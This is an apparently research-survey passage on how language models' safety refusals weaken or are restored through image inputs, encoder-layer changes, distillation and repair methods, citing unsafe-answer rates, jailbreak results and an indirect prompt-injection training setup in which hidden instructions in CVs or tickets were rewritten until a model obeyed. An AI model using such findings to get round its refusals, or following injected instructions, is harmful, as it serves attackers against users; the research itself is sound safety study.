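The best evidence on attached parts comes from models that process images. In a typical design, an encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them to the format of the language model's token vectors. The language model processes them together with the user's text. If its safety training used only text, it has never learned to refuse a request that comes with an image.

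In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested three vision-language models built on Vicuna, an open chat model. They used 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless image that the model didn't need to answer the request. The table shows the share of unsafe answers. The last row includes the researchers' own correction method, CMRM.

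| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Request with a written caption of the image | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request with a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request with the image | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request with the image, after correction | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Each model had the same weights in every row, so only the input can explain the difference. A blank image did about as much damage as a real one, and a description in words did very little damage, so the content of the image hardly mattered. The effect was smaller for a set of jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 22% with images and 13% without.

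To see what the images changed, Liu, Shang and colleagues plotted the vector that each model's last layer produced at the end of the input. Inputs with images formed one cluster and text-only inputs another. They concluded that images push the model's internal state out of the region where it had learned to refuse.

Their correction tries to push it back. CMRM measures the shift by comparing the model's state for the text alone with its state for the same text and a meaningless image, such as a blank one:

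h_corrected = h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the state is (1, 0) for the text, (0.2, 0.9) with a blank image and (0.3, 1.2) with the real image. With α = 1, the corrected state is (1.1, 0.3). This is close to the text-only state but keeps the small difference that the picture's content made. (One of the paper's equations subtracts the shift instead of adding it, which would move the state further away and is presumably a slip.)

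The correction needed no training and brought the unsafe rates close to those for text alone. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the clusters, which could have been unrelated to refusal. The correction applies to every layer. When the researchers applied a version that needs less compute, with one average shift for all requests, only to layers 5 to 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the unsafe rate was 17% instead of 4%. Setting α to 2 pushed the states too far and damaged the answers.

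CMRM may also add some caution beyond undoing the shift, since ShareGPT4V's corrected rate was lower than its rate without any image. The researchers did not test separately for exaggerated refusal, although LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by only about two points.

Safety training that includes images solves the problem more directly. In the same comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell to 2% or less after fine-tuning on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images. But such training may work only for the kind of image vectors it uses.

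Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, showed this limit in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and the newer Llama 3.2 Vision. These models normally receive image vectors from near the end of the encoder. The researchers took the vectors from earlier layers instead, without changing the image, the text or any weights, and all three models became more likely to give harmful answers. For example, when asked how to make a gun from household items alongside a harmless picture of cars, LLaVA-NeXT refused with the usual vectors but gave instructions with vectors from layer 10 or 11.

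The answers were still coherent and relevant, so the models could evidently use the unfamiliar vectors, but their refusals carried over less well. Ordinary users would not encounter this failure, because developers fix the encoder layer in advance. A developer who swapped in a different encoder or changed the layer to save computation might cause something similar. Further reinforcement learning with vectors from an earlier layer reduced harmful responses at that layer by up to 48%.

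Attached parts can also improve safety. In *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024) added a second projector, trainable safety tokens and a classifier to LLaVA-1.5-7B to help it recognise dangerous images. They first trained these parts with the rest of the model frozen, then froze the parts and trained the language model to use the information from them. The average score on a test of risky images and questions rose from 6.39 to 8.18, and the score on pornographic images rose from 1.19 to 7.49. Training the language model through a LoRA adapter in the second stage gave an average of 8.26, so adapters can carry safety training as well as new skills.

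## How a model is taught by a stronger one

In distillation, the recipient is called the student and the donor is called the teacher. Because the student learns from the teacher's outputs, not its weights, the two models can differ in size and architecture. Engineers use three main methods, which differ in the source of the training text and in how much of the teacher's prediction the student receives.

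### Training on the teacher's answers

In the simplest method, an engineer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the answers. For an answer with T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ)

where p(yₜ) is the probability that the student gives the teacher's token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is low if the student would probably have written the same thing.

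*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method is common because a teacher's full probabilities are often expensive or impossible to obtain. The method needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose weights are secret. DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which were used in the merging experiments, also learned from a larger model's written answers.

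The answers contain only what the prompts bring out. If every prompt is a mathematics problem, even a very cautious teacher has no reason to refuse, so the student sees no refusals. The training still changes the weights that the student's own refusals depend on. (Answers can also carry traits of the teacher that no reader would notice in them.)

Another weakness is exposure bias. The student learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. After an early mistake, it may be in a situation the teacher's answers never covered.

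### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The second method uses the same answers but also records the probability that the teacher gave to every possible token at every position. The loss becomes

L = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)]

where q(v) and p(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v at position t. The inner sum is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero only if they match exactly.

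Reverse KL divergence swaps the two models:

Σᵥ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

Suppose a teacher begins half its proofs in one way and half in another. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student that uses only one of the two openings. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalises this omission much less but heavily penalises a student that uses a third opening. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) calls the first effect mode-covering and the second mode-seeking.

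The teacher's probabilities carry more information than its written answers because they cover every token it could have chosen, including those of a refusal it was very unlikely to write. To use them, the engineer needs access to the probabilities, and the teacher and student normally need the same vocabulary.

### On-policy distillation

In the third method, the student writes and the teacher scores:

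1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes its own probabilities at each position, without writing anything.
3. The engineer updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The updated student answers new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the student's own text:

L = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)], with y written by the student

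Computing the whole inner sum is expensive. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes two cheaper versions, one using only the tokens that the student considers most likely and the other using only the token it wrote. The second version gives each written token a score:

Aₜ = log q(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)

A positive score means that the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. Training makes the student more likely to produce tokens with positive scores and less likely to produce those with negative scores.

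This resembles reinforcement learning, except that reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer and here every token gets a score. Yang, Liu and colleagues show that the two are mathematically equivalent under certain conditions. For any reference model, such as the student before training, on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning with the reward

r = log[q(y)/p_ref(y)]

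and a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the reference. Emulated fine-tuning uses the same kind of implied reward.

Yang, Liu and colleagues then multiply the reward by a factor λ. Apart from a constant, the best possible student satisfies

log p = λ log q + (1 − λ) log p_ref

This λ works much like a merge coefficient, but on log probabilities instead of weights. At λ = 1 the student copies the teacher, and above 1 it goes further than the teacher in the same direction. With specialists in mathematics and programming, a λ above 1 produced a single student that outperformed all its teachers. But the formula applies to every change in a specialist, not only its gains in skill. If a specialist had also become more willing to comply with harmful requests, a λ above 1 would in principle exaggerate that too.

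### One token position

Suppose a model is about to answer a mathematics problem and can begin with one of only three tokens. It gives each token a raw score before it computes probabilities. The last three columns show how strongly each method pushes that score up or down.

| Token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from a written answer | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
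|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.38 |
| "First" | 0.29 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| "Sorry" | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.19 |

Here the teacher's written answer began with "Let", so the loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20. Training on this answer counts every other token as wrong, so it pushes "First" down about twice as hard as forward KL does, even though the teacher begins 29% of its answers with "First". Other answers would correct this, and averaged over very many of them, the push equals that of forward KL.

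The forward KL divergence is 0.36 and the reverse is 0.41. The two differ most on "Sorry", which the student produces ten times as often as the teacher. Reverse KL pushes down the student's probability of that word about twice as strongly as forward KL does.

If the engineer scores only the token the student wrote, "Let" gets +0.85, "First" gets −0.73 and "Sorry" gets −2.30. The student writes "Sorry" only one time in ten, so the largest penalty rarely applies. Averaging these scores over the student's choices gives the pushes in the last column.

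Discouraging "Sorry" is appropriate here because the problem is harmless. How the training generalises, rather than the loss itself, determines whether the student will also apologise less when it gets a harmful request.

### Several specialists, one student

Developers now use on-policy distillation for the same purpose as merging, to combine several specialists into one model. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on a broad set of examples. They then make several copies and train each with reinforcement learning in a different field. Finally, they distil all the specialists into the original fine-tuned model, sending each prompt to the specialist in that field.

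The researchers compared this with other ways of combining skills, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They trained specialist models in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement over the starting model the combined model kept.

| Method | Mathematics | Following instructions | Software | Average |
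|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning, one field after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Reinforcement learning, all fields mixed | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Averaging's poor result is not surprising, because the average of three siblings contains only a third of each one's weight changes. Task arithmetic is a fairer comparison, and it did much better. On software, MOPD solved 50.4% of the problems and task arithmetic solved 48.8%, a difference of eight problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The gap in mathematics is larger, but overall the experiment shows only a moderate advantage for MOPD over good merging.

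Other researchers have found even smaller differences between the methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study by Xie and colleagues of text specialists trained from the same model, in which carefully tuned training on teachers' answers matched MOPD and merging recovered most of the gains. For models that also process images, a merge closed 67% of the gap between the starting model and its teachers before any distillation.

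A stronger teacher does not always improve the student. Ma, Wei and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The original specialist had raised the student's average score on two competition tests from 50% to 58%, but with the larger teacher the student ended at 49%. When they used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position instead of only the written token, training collapsed and the student solved less than 1% of the problems.

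The larger teacher's predictions differed much more from the student's at the start (a reverse KL divergence of about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04). It therefore assigned low probability to much of the student's text, and most of its scores were penalties. Like merging, this form of distillation works best between closely related models, though the formula doesn't require this. A developer using another company's well-behaved model as a safety teacher might run into the same problem.

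None of the three fields in these experiments was safety, and the researchers did not measure refusals.

### Use in released models

Xiaomi used MOPD to train MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists safety alignment among the fields in which the company trained specialists, although Ma, Wei and colleagues do not include safety in their list of the model's teachers. For safety and helpfulness, another language model judged the answers against detailed criteria.

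Xiaomi published scores for the student before and after distillation on 12 tests, none of them a safety test. The score on a mathematics competition rose from 89.3 to 94.1, and the score on a set of software problems rose from 67.8 to 73.4, but the creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The best available teacher for creative writing was the student's own earlier version, so distillation should have left that score roughly unchanged. The drop may be noise. If it isn't, learning other skills can weaken a behaviour the student already had, and safety behaviour could weaken in the same way without any of the 12 tests detecting it.

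DeepSeek replaced an entire stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company's description of the distillation stage mentions experts in mathematics and programming but no safety teacher, and it gives no before-and-after safety scores.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The student had already gone through reinforcement learning in many fields, including safety. NVIDIA then trained more than ten teachers, distilled them into the student, trained more teachers from the result, and distilled again. The table shows some of the scores.

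| Test | Student before | Student after both rounds | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks at a command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| OmniScience (avoiding false answers) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the student closed only 17% of its gap with the teacher. NVIDIA attributes this to the teacher having learned to reason from another model's solutions, which the student had never seen. On-policy distillation scores only what the student writes, so it can't easily teach a line of reasoning that the student rarely begins.

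When the student behaved too differently from the teacher, NVIDIA first fine-tuned it briefly on the teacher's kind of data. On a test of office work, the student scored 46.7 after distillation with this preparation and 35.3 without it. So developers sometimes combine written answers with on-policy scoring.

NVIDIA and DeepSeek disagree about how much of the teacher's prediction to use. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because scoring only the token the student wrote made training noisy and often unstable. NVIDIA found that matching more of the distribution gave consistently worse results on some tool-use tasks, possibly because a teacher's predictions become unreliable on text it would never have written itself, and matching all of them copies the errors too.

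One of NVIDIA's teachers specialised in safety. It learned to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as a CV or a support ticket. One model repeatedly rewrote the hidden instructions until a second, smaller model followed them, and NVIDIA kept only the successful attacks. The teacher passed a test if it did not carry out the attacker's action.

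NVIDIA did not report how much of this resistance reached the student. Neither the scores before and after distillation nor the comparison of the finished model with its rivals includes a safety test. The closest to one is OmniScience, on which the student gained 80% of the teacher's advantage in avoiding false answers. That teacher had been trained to decline to answer when uncertain, so the result suggests that distillation can pass on a tendency to decline, though declining out of uncertainty is quite different from refusing to give a dangerous answer.

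*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports an outside test of the finished model without additional defences. Hidden instructions succeeded in 48.6% of 105 attacks, and harmful instructions given directly succeeded in 70.5% of another 105. Without the same test on the student before distillation, or on the safety teacher, we can't tell whether resistance to these attacks failed to transfer or was never strong enough.

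The practice has since spread. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam with just two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

For a later model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used an alignment teacher trained on human preferences, which scored 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. It also used a frozen copy of the student as a teacher for prompts that belonged to no specialist. The copy's scores are zero while the student matches it, and they pull the student back once it drifts. A similar copy could in principle protect refusals, as long as the prompts sent to it include harmful requests. NVIDIA's published evaluation of this model has no refusal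 test either.

In all these systems, each prompt normally goes to a single teacher, so a safety teacher scores only the prompts that developers send to it. If a harmful request is written as a programming task, the programming teacher may score the student's answer, possibly without anyone having checked whether that teacher still refuses such requests.

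## What distillation does to the student's refusals

Most of the six distilled reasoning models that DeepSeek released in January 2025 had no safety training before distillation, so they could not have lost any, although they are often used as examples of such a loss. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 written answers, most of them from its own reasoning model. Researchers later found some of the distilled models less safe than official chat models from the same families.

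### Where DeepSeek's students started

Sources disagree about which models DeepSeek started from. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists a chat model as the starting point for each of the six students. NVIDIA's page for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student also lists one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lists pretrained models for five of the six.

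| Student | Starting model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pretrained |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pretrained |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Pretrained |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Pretrained |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat |

DeepSeek's model card gives the same list and adds that the 8-billion-parameter student derives from "Llama3.1-8B-Base". DeepSeek trained the models, so its account should be definitive.

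Only the 70-billion-parameter student therefore allows a real before-and-after comparison. For the other five, the official chat model is a sibling. DeepSeek turned the pretrained model into a reasoning model, and Alibaba or Meta separately turned it into a chat model. Comparing the siblings can help someone choose between them, but a gap doesn't mean that distillation removed anything. To find out what distillation did to these five, a researcher would have to test the pretrained models too. (The ReasonAny merging results still hold, because they treat the distilled model as a finished donor and measure its compliance directly.)

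### Scores in Chinese

Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested all six students on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese safety test. One part uses multiple-choice questions to measure whether a model recognises risky content, and the other consists of risky questions that the model should decline to answer. The table compares each student with the official chat model.

| Student | Risk recognised: chat model | Risk recognised: student | Refused: chat model | Refused: student | Harmful answers: chat model | Harmful answers: student |
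|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 87.4% | 82.6% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% | 82.1% | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% | 81.9% | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% | 76.5% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% | 66.5% | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% | 54.4% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |

(The refusal and harm columns don't add up to 100%, because a model can answer a risky question harmlessly.)

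In the one valid before-and-after comparison, the 70-billion-parameter student became worse at recognising risky content after distillation but gave fewer harmful answers. Of 463 risky questions (a total inferred from the percentages), it refused 255, up from 243, and answered 16 harmfully, down from 32. The extra refusals could easily be chance, though the fall in harmful answers probably isn't. The refusal rate fell from 25.9% to 19.8% on discriminatory questions but rose from 72.2% to 81.2% on questions that violated the test's list of values.

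Zhang, Lei and colleagues concluded that distillation generally harmed safety, but they based this mainly on the multiple-choice scores and on pairs of sibling models, which share a base model but are not before-and-after versions of each other. The five students that began as pretrained models refused about 60% of the risky questions. These students had no earlier safety training, so they may well have learned some of this refusal behaviour from DeepSeek's data.

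The researchers also fine-tuned the whole series, including DeepSeek-R1, on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with step-by-step reasoning. On average, refusals rose by 18 points and harmful answers fell by 1.5 points, with no notable loss in mathematics, science or programming. Developers could evidently add much of the missing safety after distillation.

### Toxicity, stereotypes and privacy

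In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour. They compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned baselines and grouped the reasoning models by how developers had trained them to reason.

The distilled models' answers had an average toxicity score of 20.28%, compared with 17.72% for the baselines, on about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. On about 3,500 prompts concerning stereotypes, a judge model labelled 10.50% of the distilled models' answers as stereotyped and 4.91% of the baselines'. The distilled models leaked private information less often. By far the largest difference was on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, where the safety score fell from 80% to 20%.

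The other training methods raised toxicity more, to 31.37% for reinforcement learning and 41.93% for fine-tuning on written reasoning. Such fine-tuning can also be distillation, if a stronger model wrote the reasoning, so these figures don't cleanly rank the methods.

If any of the distilled models began as pretrained models, as five of DeepSeek's did, their differences from the baselines can't be called losses either.

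### Distilling a harmless task

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting with chat models and testing them before and after distillation. Each student had 2 or 3 billion parameters and learned from a chat model in the same family with 7 to 9 billion. The training data was Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. The loss gave equal weight to Dolly's answers and to the forward KL divergence from the teacher.

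The researchers varied one detail, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. They distilled each student once with the template and once with plain text, then tested every version with the template, as in normal use. The table shows harmful response rates on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another list of harmful requests.

| Student | HarmBench: before | HarmBench: plain text | HarmBench: template | SORRY-Bench: before | SORRY-Bench: plain text | SORRY-Bench: template |
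|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Distillation with the template made every student less safe on both tests, although the data contained nothing harmful. Distillation with plain text reduced safety much less, but it also improved instruction-following less. Scores rose from 20–22 to 24–25 with plain text and to 29–30 with the template.

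Fine-tuning without a teacher can also cause this kind of damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly's answers, using the template, raised the HarmBench rate to 31.9% for Qwen, 22.5% for Llama and 13.3% for Gemma. Distillation had about the same effect on Qwen, but learning from the teacher's probabilities did more harm to Llama and Gemma.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling with plain text and then using the model with its normal template. This may partly hide the damage, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave the template out. In the paper's tests without the template, the Qwen student distilled on plain text complied with 57.7% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 44.9% before distillation, even though its compliance rate with the template had fallen slightly. Across the six comparisons without a template, plain-text distillation was safer in three, less safe in two and level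 in one.

In further runs with Llama and Gemma, the researchers gave the template to only the teacher or only the student. Llama's HarmBench rate in these runs was 11.4% and 13.4%, close to its rate before distillation. They conclude that the student's template matters most, but from these figures the largest losses appear to occur when both models use it. A student may also learn less from a teacher that receives the prompt in a different format, which would preserve its refusals along with the rest of its earlier behaviour.

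The researchers measured each student's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, before and after distillation. The similarity between the two directions, where 1 means no change, was 0.97–0.99 after plain-text distillation and 0.53–0.75 after distillation with the template. This measure isn't reliable on its own, because Llama's direction barely changed with plain text (0.97) but its HarmBench rate more than doubled.

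### Distilling the refusals themselves

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether distilling a teacher's refusals strengthens the student's, as one might expect if harmless data weakens them. They gave the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, about 28,000 prompts on unsafe subjects in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on its answers. They then tested these students on 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data.

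The teacher complied with only 3.1% of the test prompts, but all three students complied more often after learning from it. The table also shows a second experiment, in which the researchers kept only the teacher's simple refusals.

| Student | Harmful: before | Harmful: all answers | Harmful: simple refusals | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: all answers | GSM8K: simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
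| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Llama's increase could easily have been due to chance, but repeated training runs confirmed the other two increases. Training all of Gemma's weights gave 19.8%, so using adapters was not the cause. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

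Part of Qwen's increase in unsafe answers may reflect better language skills. Before training, 87% of its answers in Swahili were garbled or irrelevant, and the judge counted these as invalid, not unsafe. After training, the share of invalid answers fell by about ten percentage points, and the share of unsafe ones rose correspondingly. Some of the original model's apparent safety in Swahili was therefore due to its inability to answer.

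The second experiment gives the best clue to what went wrong. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without becoming harmful. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, and roughly halved Gemma's harmful response rate compared with training on all the answers.

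Some of the benefit may come from training less, because the filtered set was smaller. The test also can't detect exaggerated refusal. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, continued fine-tuning on refusals caused this problem.

### Why a student's refusals weaken

Forgetting is the most general explanation, since the usual distillation losses preserve only behaviour that appears in the training examples. Models distilled from o1-mini lost 5 to 8 points on school mathematics after training on safety prompts, which looks like forgetting. But forgetting alone can't explain their unsafe answers, because when Llama and Qwen were trained on simple refusals, their mathematics scores fell just as much and they still became safer.

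Distillation is especially likely to weaken refusals if the training data contains none. About 78% of the examples that DeepSeek gave its students were mathematics, programming, science and logic. The rest covered writing, factual questions, role-play and similar tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't mention refusals among them, though DeepSeek reused some of its earlier chat model's training data, which may have included a few. Dolly is a clearer case of training data without refusals. Each harmless example makes the student a little more likely to begin by helping, and no example offsets this for harmful requests.

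A student can also copy the style of a teacher's cautious answers without learning when caution is needed. Suppose one user asks the teacher about the history of chemical weapons and another asks how to make them. The teacher answers the first question and refuses the second. The student's training data contains both responses but not the reasoning for treating the questions differently, so the student may learn that discussing chemical weapons is usually fine.

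This would explain why removing boundary answers helped. It also means that the most superficial refusals were the best training data, at least for this test. They may not last, however, since harmless fine-tuning easily overwrote stock refusals in the earlier experiments.

Finally, the teacher's own refusals may have gaps. DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, which both come from the same pretrained model. It asked each model 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, then repeated the test with jailbreak instructions attached. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

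| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with an external filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The filter searches users' messages for risky keywords and sends the conversations it flags to DeepSeek-V3 for review. A student can't learn this protection from the teacher's raw answers, because the filter runs outside the teacher model.

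The reasoning text is a further weakness. On HarmBench, the judge rated DeepSeek-R1's output unsafe in 42% of cases when it was given only the final answer, and in 65% when it was also given the reasoning. DeepSeek attributes the model's poor HarmBench result largely to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. DeepSeek's students learned to write both reasoning and answers from a version of DeepSeek-R1 that had not yet had its final round of reinforcement learning, so these scores only approximate their teacher's.

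Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that distillation amplifies such gaps. That is possible, but a few flawed answers seem unlikely to explain why their Gemma student complied seven times as often as its teacher. The teacher's gaps can hardly have mattered in the Dolly experiments, because the training prompts were harmless.

### Sending harmful prompts to a safe teacher

Distillation can restore refusals if the training includes harmful prompts and a safe model supplies the target probabilities for them. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. They first corrupted three chat models by fine-tuning them on a useful skill, such as writing database queries in SQL, together with 1,500 harmful examples.

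To repair a model, they used two frozen teachers. The original chat model handled harmful prompts, and the corrupted model, which had the new skill, handled ordinary tasks. The loss was the forward KL divergence from the chosen teacher, simplified by treating all but the teacher's most likely tokens as one. (Despite the method's name, the published algorithm has no step in which the student writes its own answers.)

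The table shows the results when the corruption and the repair both used the model's normal chat template.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: corrupted | Harmful: repaired | SQL: corrupted | SQL: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 69.3% | 68.9% |

The repair removed nearly all the added harm and kept the skill. RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights, did nearly as well here for Llama and Gemma, but was less reliable when the attacker had used an unusual template. In that case, after a repair with the normal template, Llama still complied with 47.6% of harmful prompts under RESTA and 2.3% under distillation.

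The new method also has limits. When the attacker used the normal template and the repair used plain text, Llama complied with 28.3% of harmful plain-text prompts, compared with 18.6% for the original model, and its SQL score fell to 56.6%.

These experiments show that a student can relearn refusals from a teacher's probabilities without losing a skill, which supports including a safety teacher in the multi-teacher systems that developers now use. But the experiments repaired deliberately corrupted models, so they don't directly show that the method would prevent the gradual losses caused by harmless distillation.

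### Teaching the reasoning behind a refusal

Another approach, deliberative alignment, trains the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its refusals. Engineers give the teacher, a reasoning model, a prompt and the relevant safety rules, and it reasons about the rules before answering. They discard unsafe answers and fine-tune the student on the remaining reasoning and answers, leaving the rules out of the prompt so that the student has to recall them.

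*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested distillation with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Distillation can make students safer, but the result depended on the teacher. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. Teachers that shared a starting model with the student didn't always make it safer either.

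A weak teacher could also damage the student's other abilities. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half its score on general tests after learning from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model.

Most of the teachers were DeepSeek's distilled models, which have safety gaps themselves. They were still usable because a judge model, Llama Guard 3, filtered out their unsafe answers before training. The o1-mini experiment had no such filter, so the students trained on all of the teacher's outputs.

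Even the trained students weren't consistently safe. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer at first drew mostly safe ones. The unsafe answers also tended to be closer to the original student's predictions, so the researchers attribute them to behaviour that distillation had not removed. Another possible explanation is that training changed refusals the most, so any answer that isn't a refusal will look more like the original model's.

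They used this pattern to choose among the eight answers, taking the one whose internal activity least resembled the original model's. This selection step, rather than the distillation itself, cut successful attacks by 28–35% on three safety tests, but it also lowered scores by 8% on GSM8K and 11% on MMLU.

### Anthropic's claim about illicit distillation

Anthropic has claimed more broadly that models distilled by competitors without permission lack necessary safeguards. The claim appears in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Elsewhere in the statement, Anthropic more cautiously calls such models "unlikely to retain" protections against uses such as developing biological weapons.

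Anthropic cited internet addresses, shared payment methods, account data and the timing of requests as evidence of who had collected the answers and how. It gave no refusal scores for the resulting models, so its statement about their safeguards is a prediction. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the statement to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

The prediction is plausible for some kinds of safeguard. According to Anthropic, the campaigns mostly sought reasoning, programming and tool use, so the collected answers probably contained few refusals. A student also wouldn't acquire filters or account checks that operate outside Claude. But a developer can give a distilled model its own safety training, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues did with DeepSeek's models. Their example doesn't show how often these companies do so.

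Developers can use distillation to teach a model to avoid certain subjects. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

The controlled studies above don't test the claim directly, because none uses a model known to come from these campaigns. A direct test would be to train two copies of one safety-trained model, one on Claude's answers and the other on a different teacher's answers to the same prompts, and compare both with the original.

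## Traits that pass from teacher to student through unrelated data

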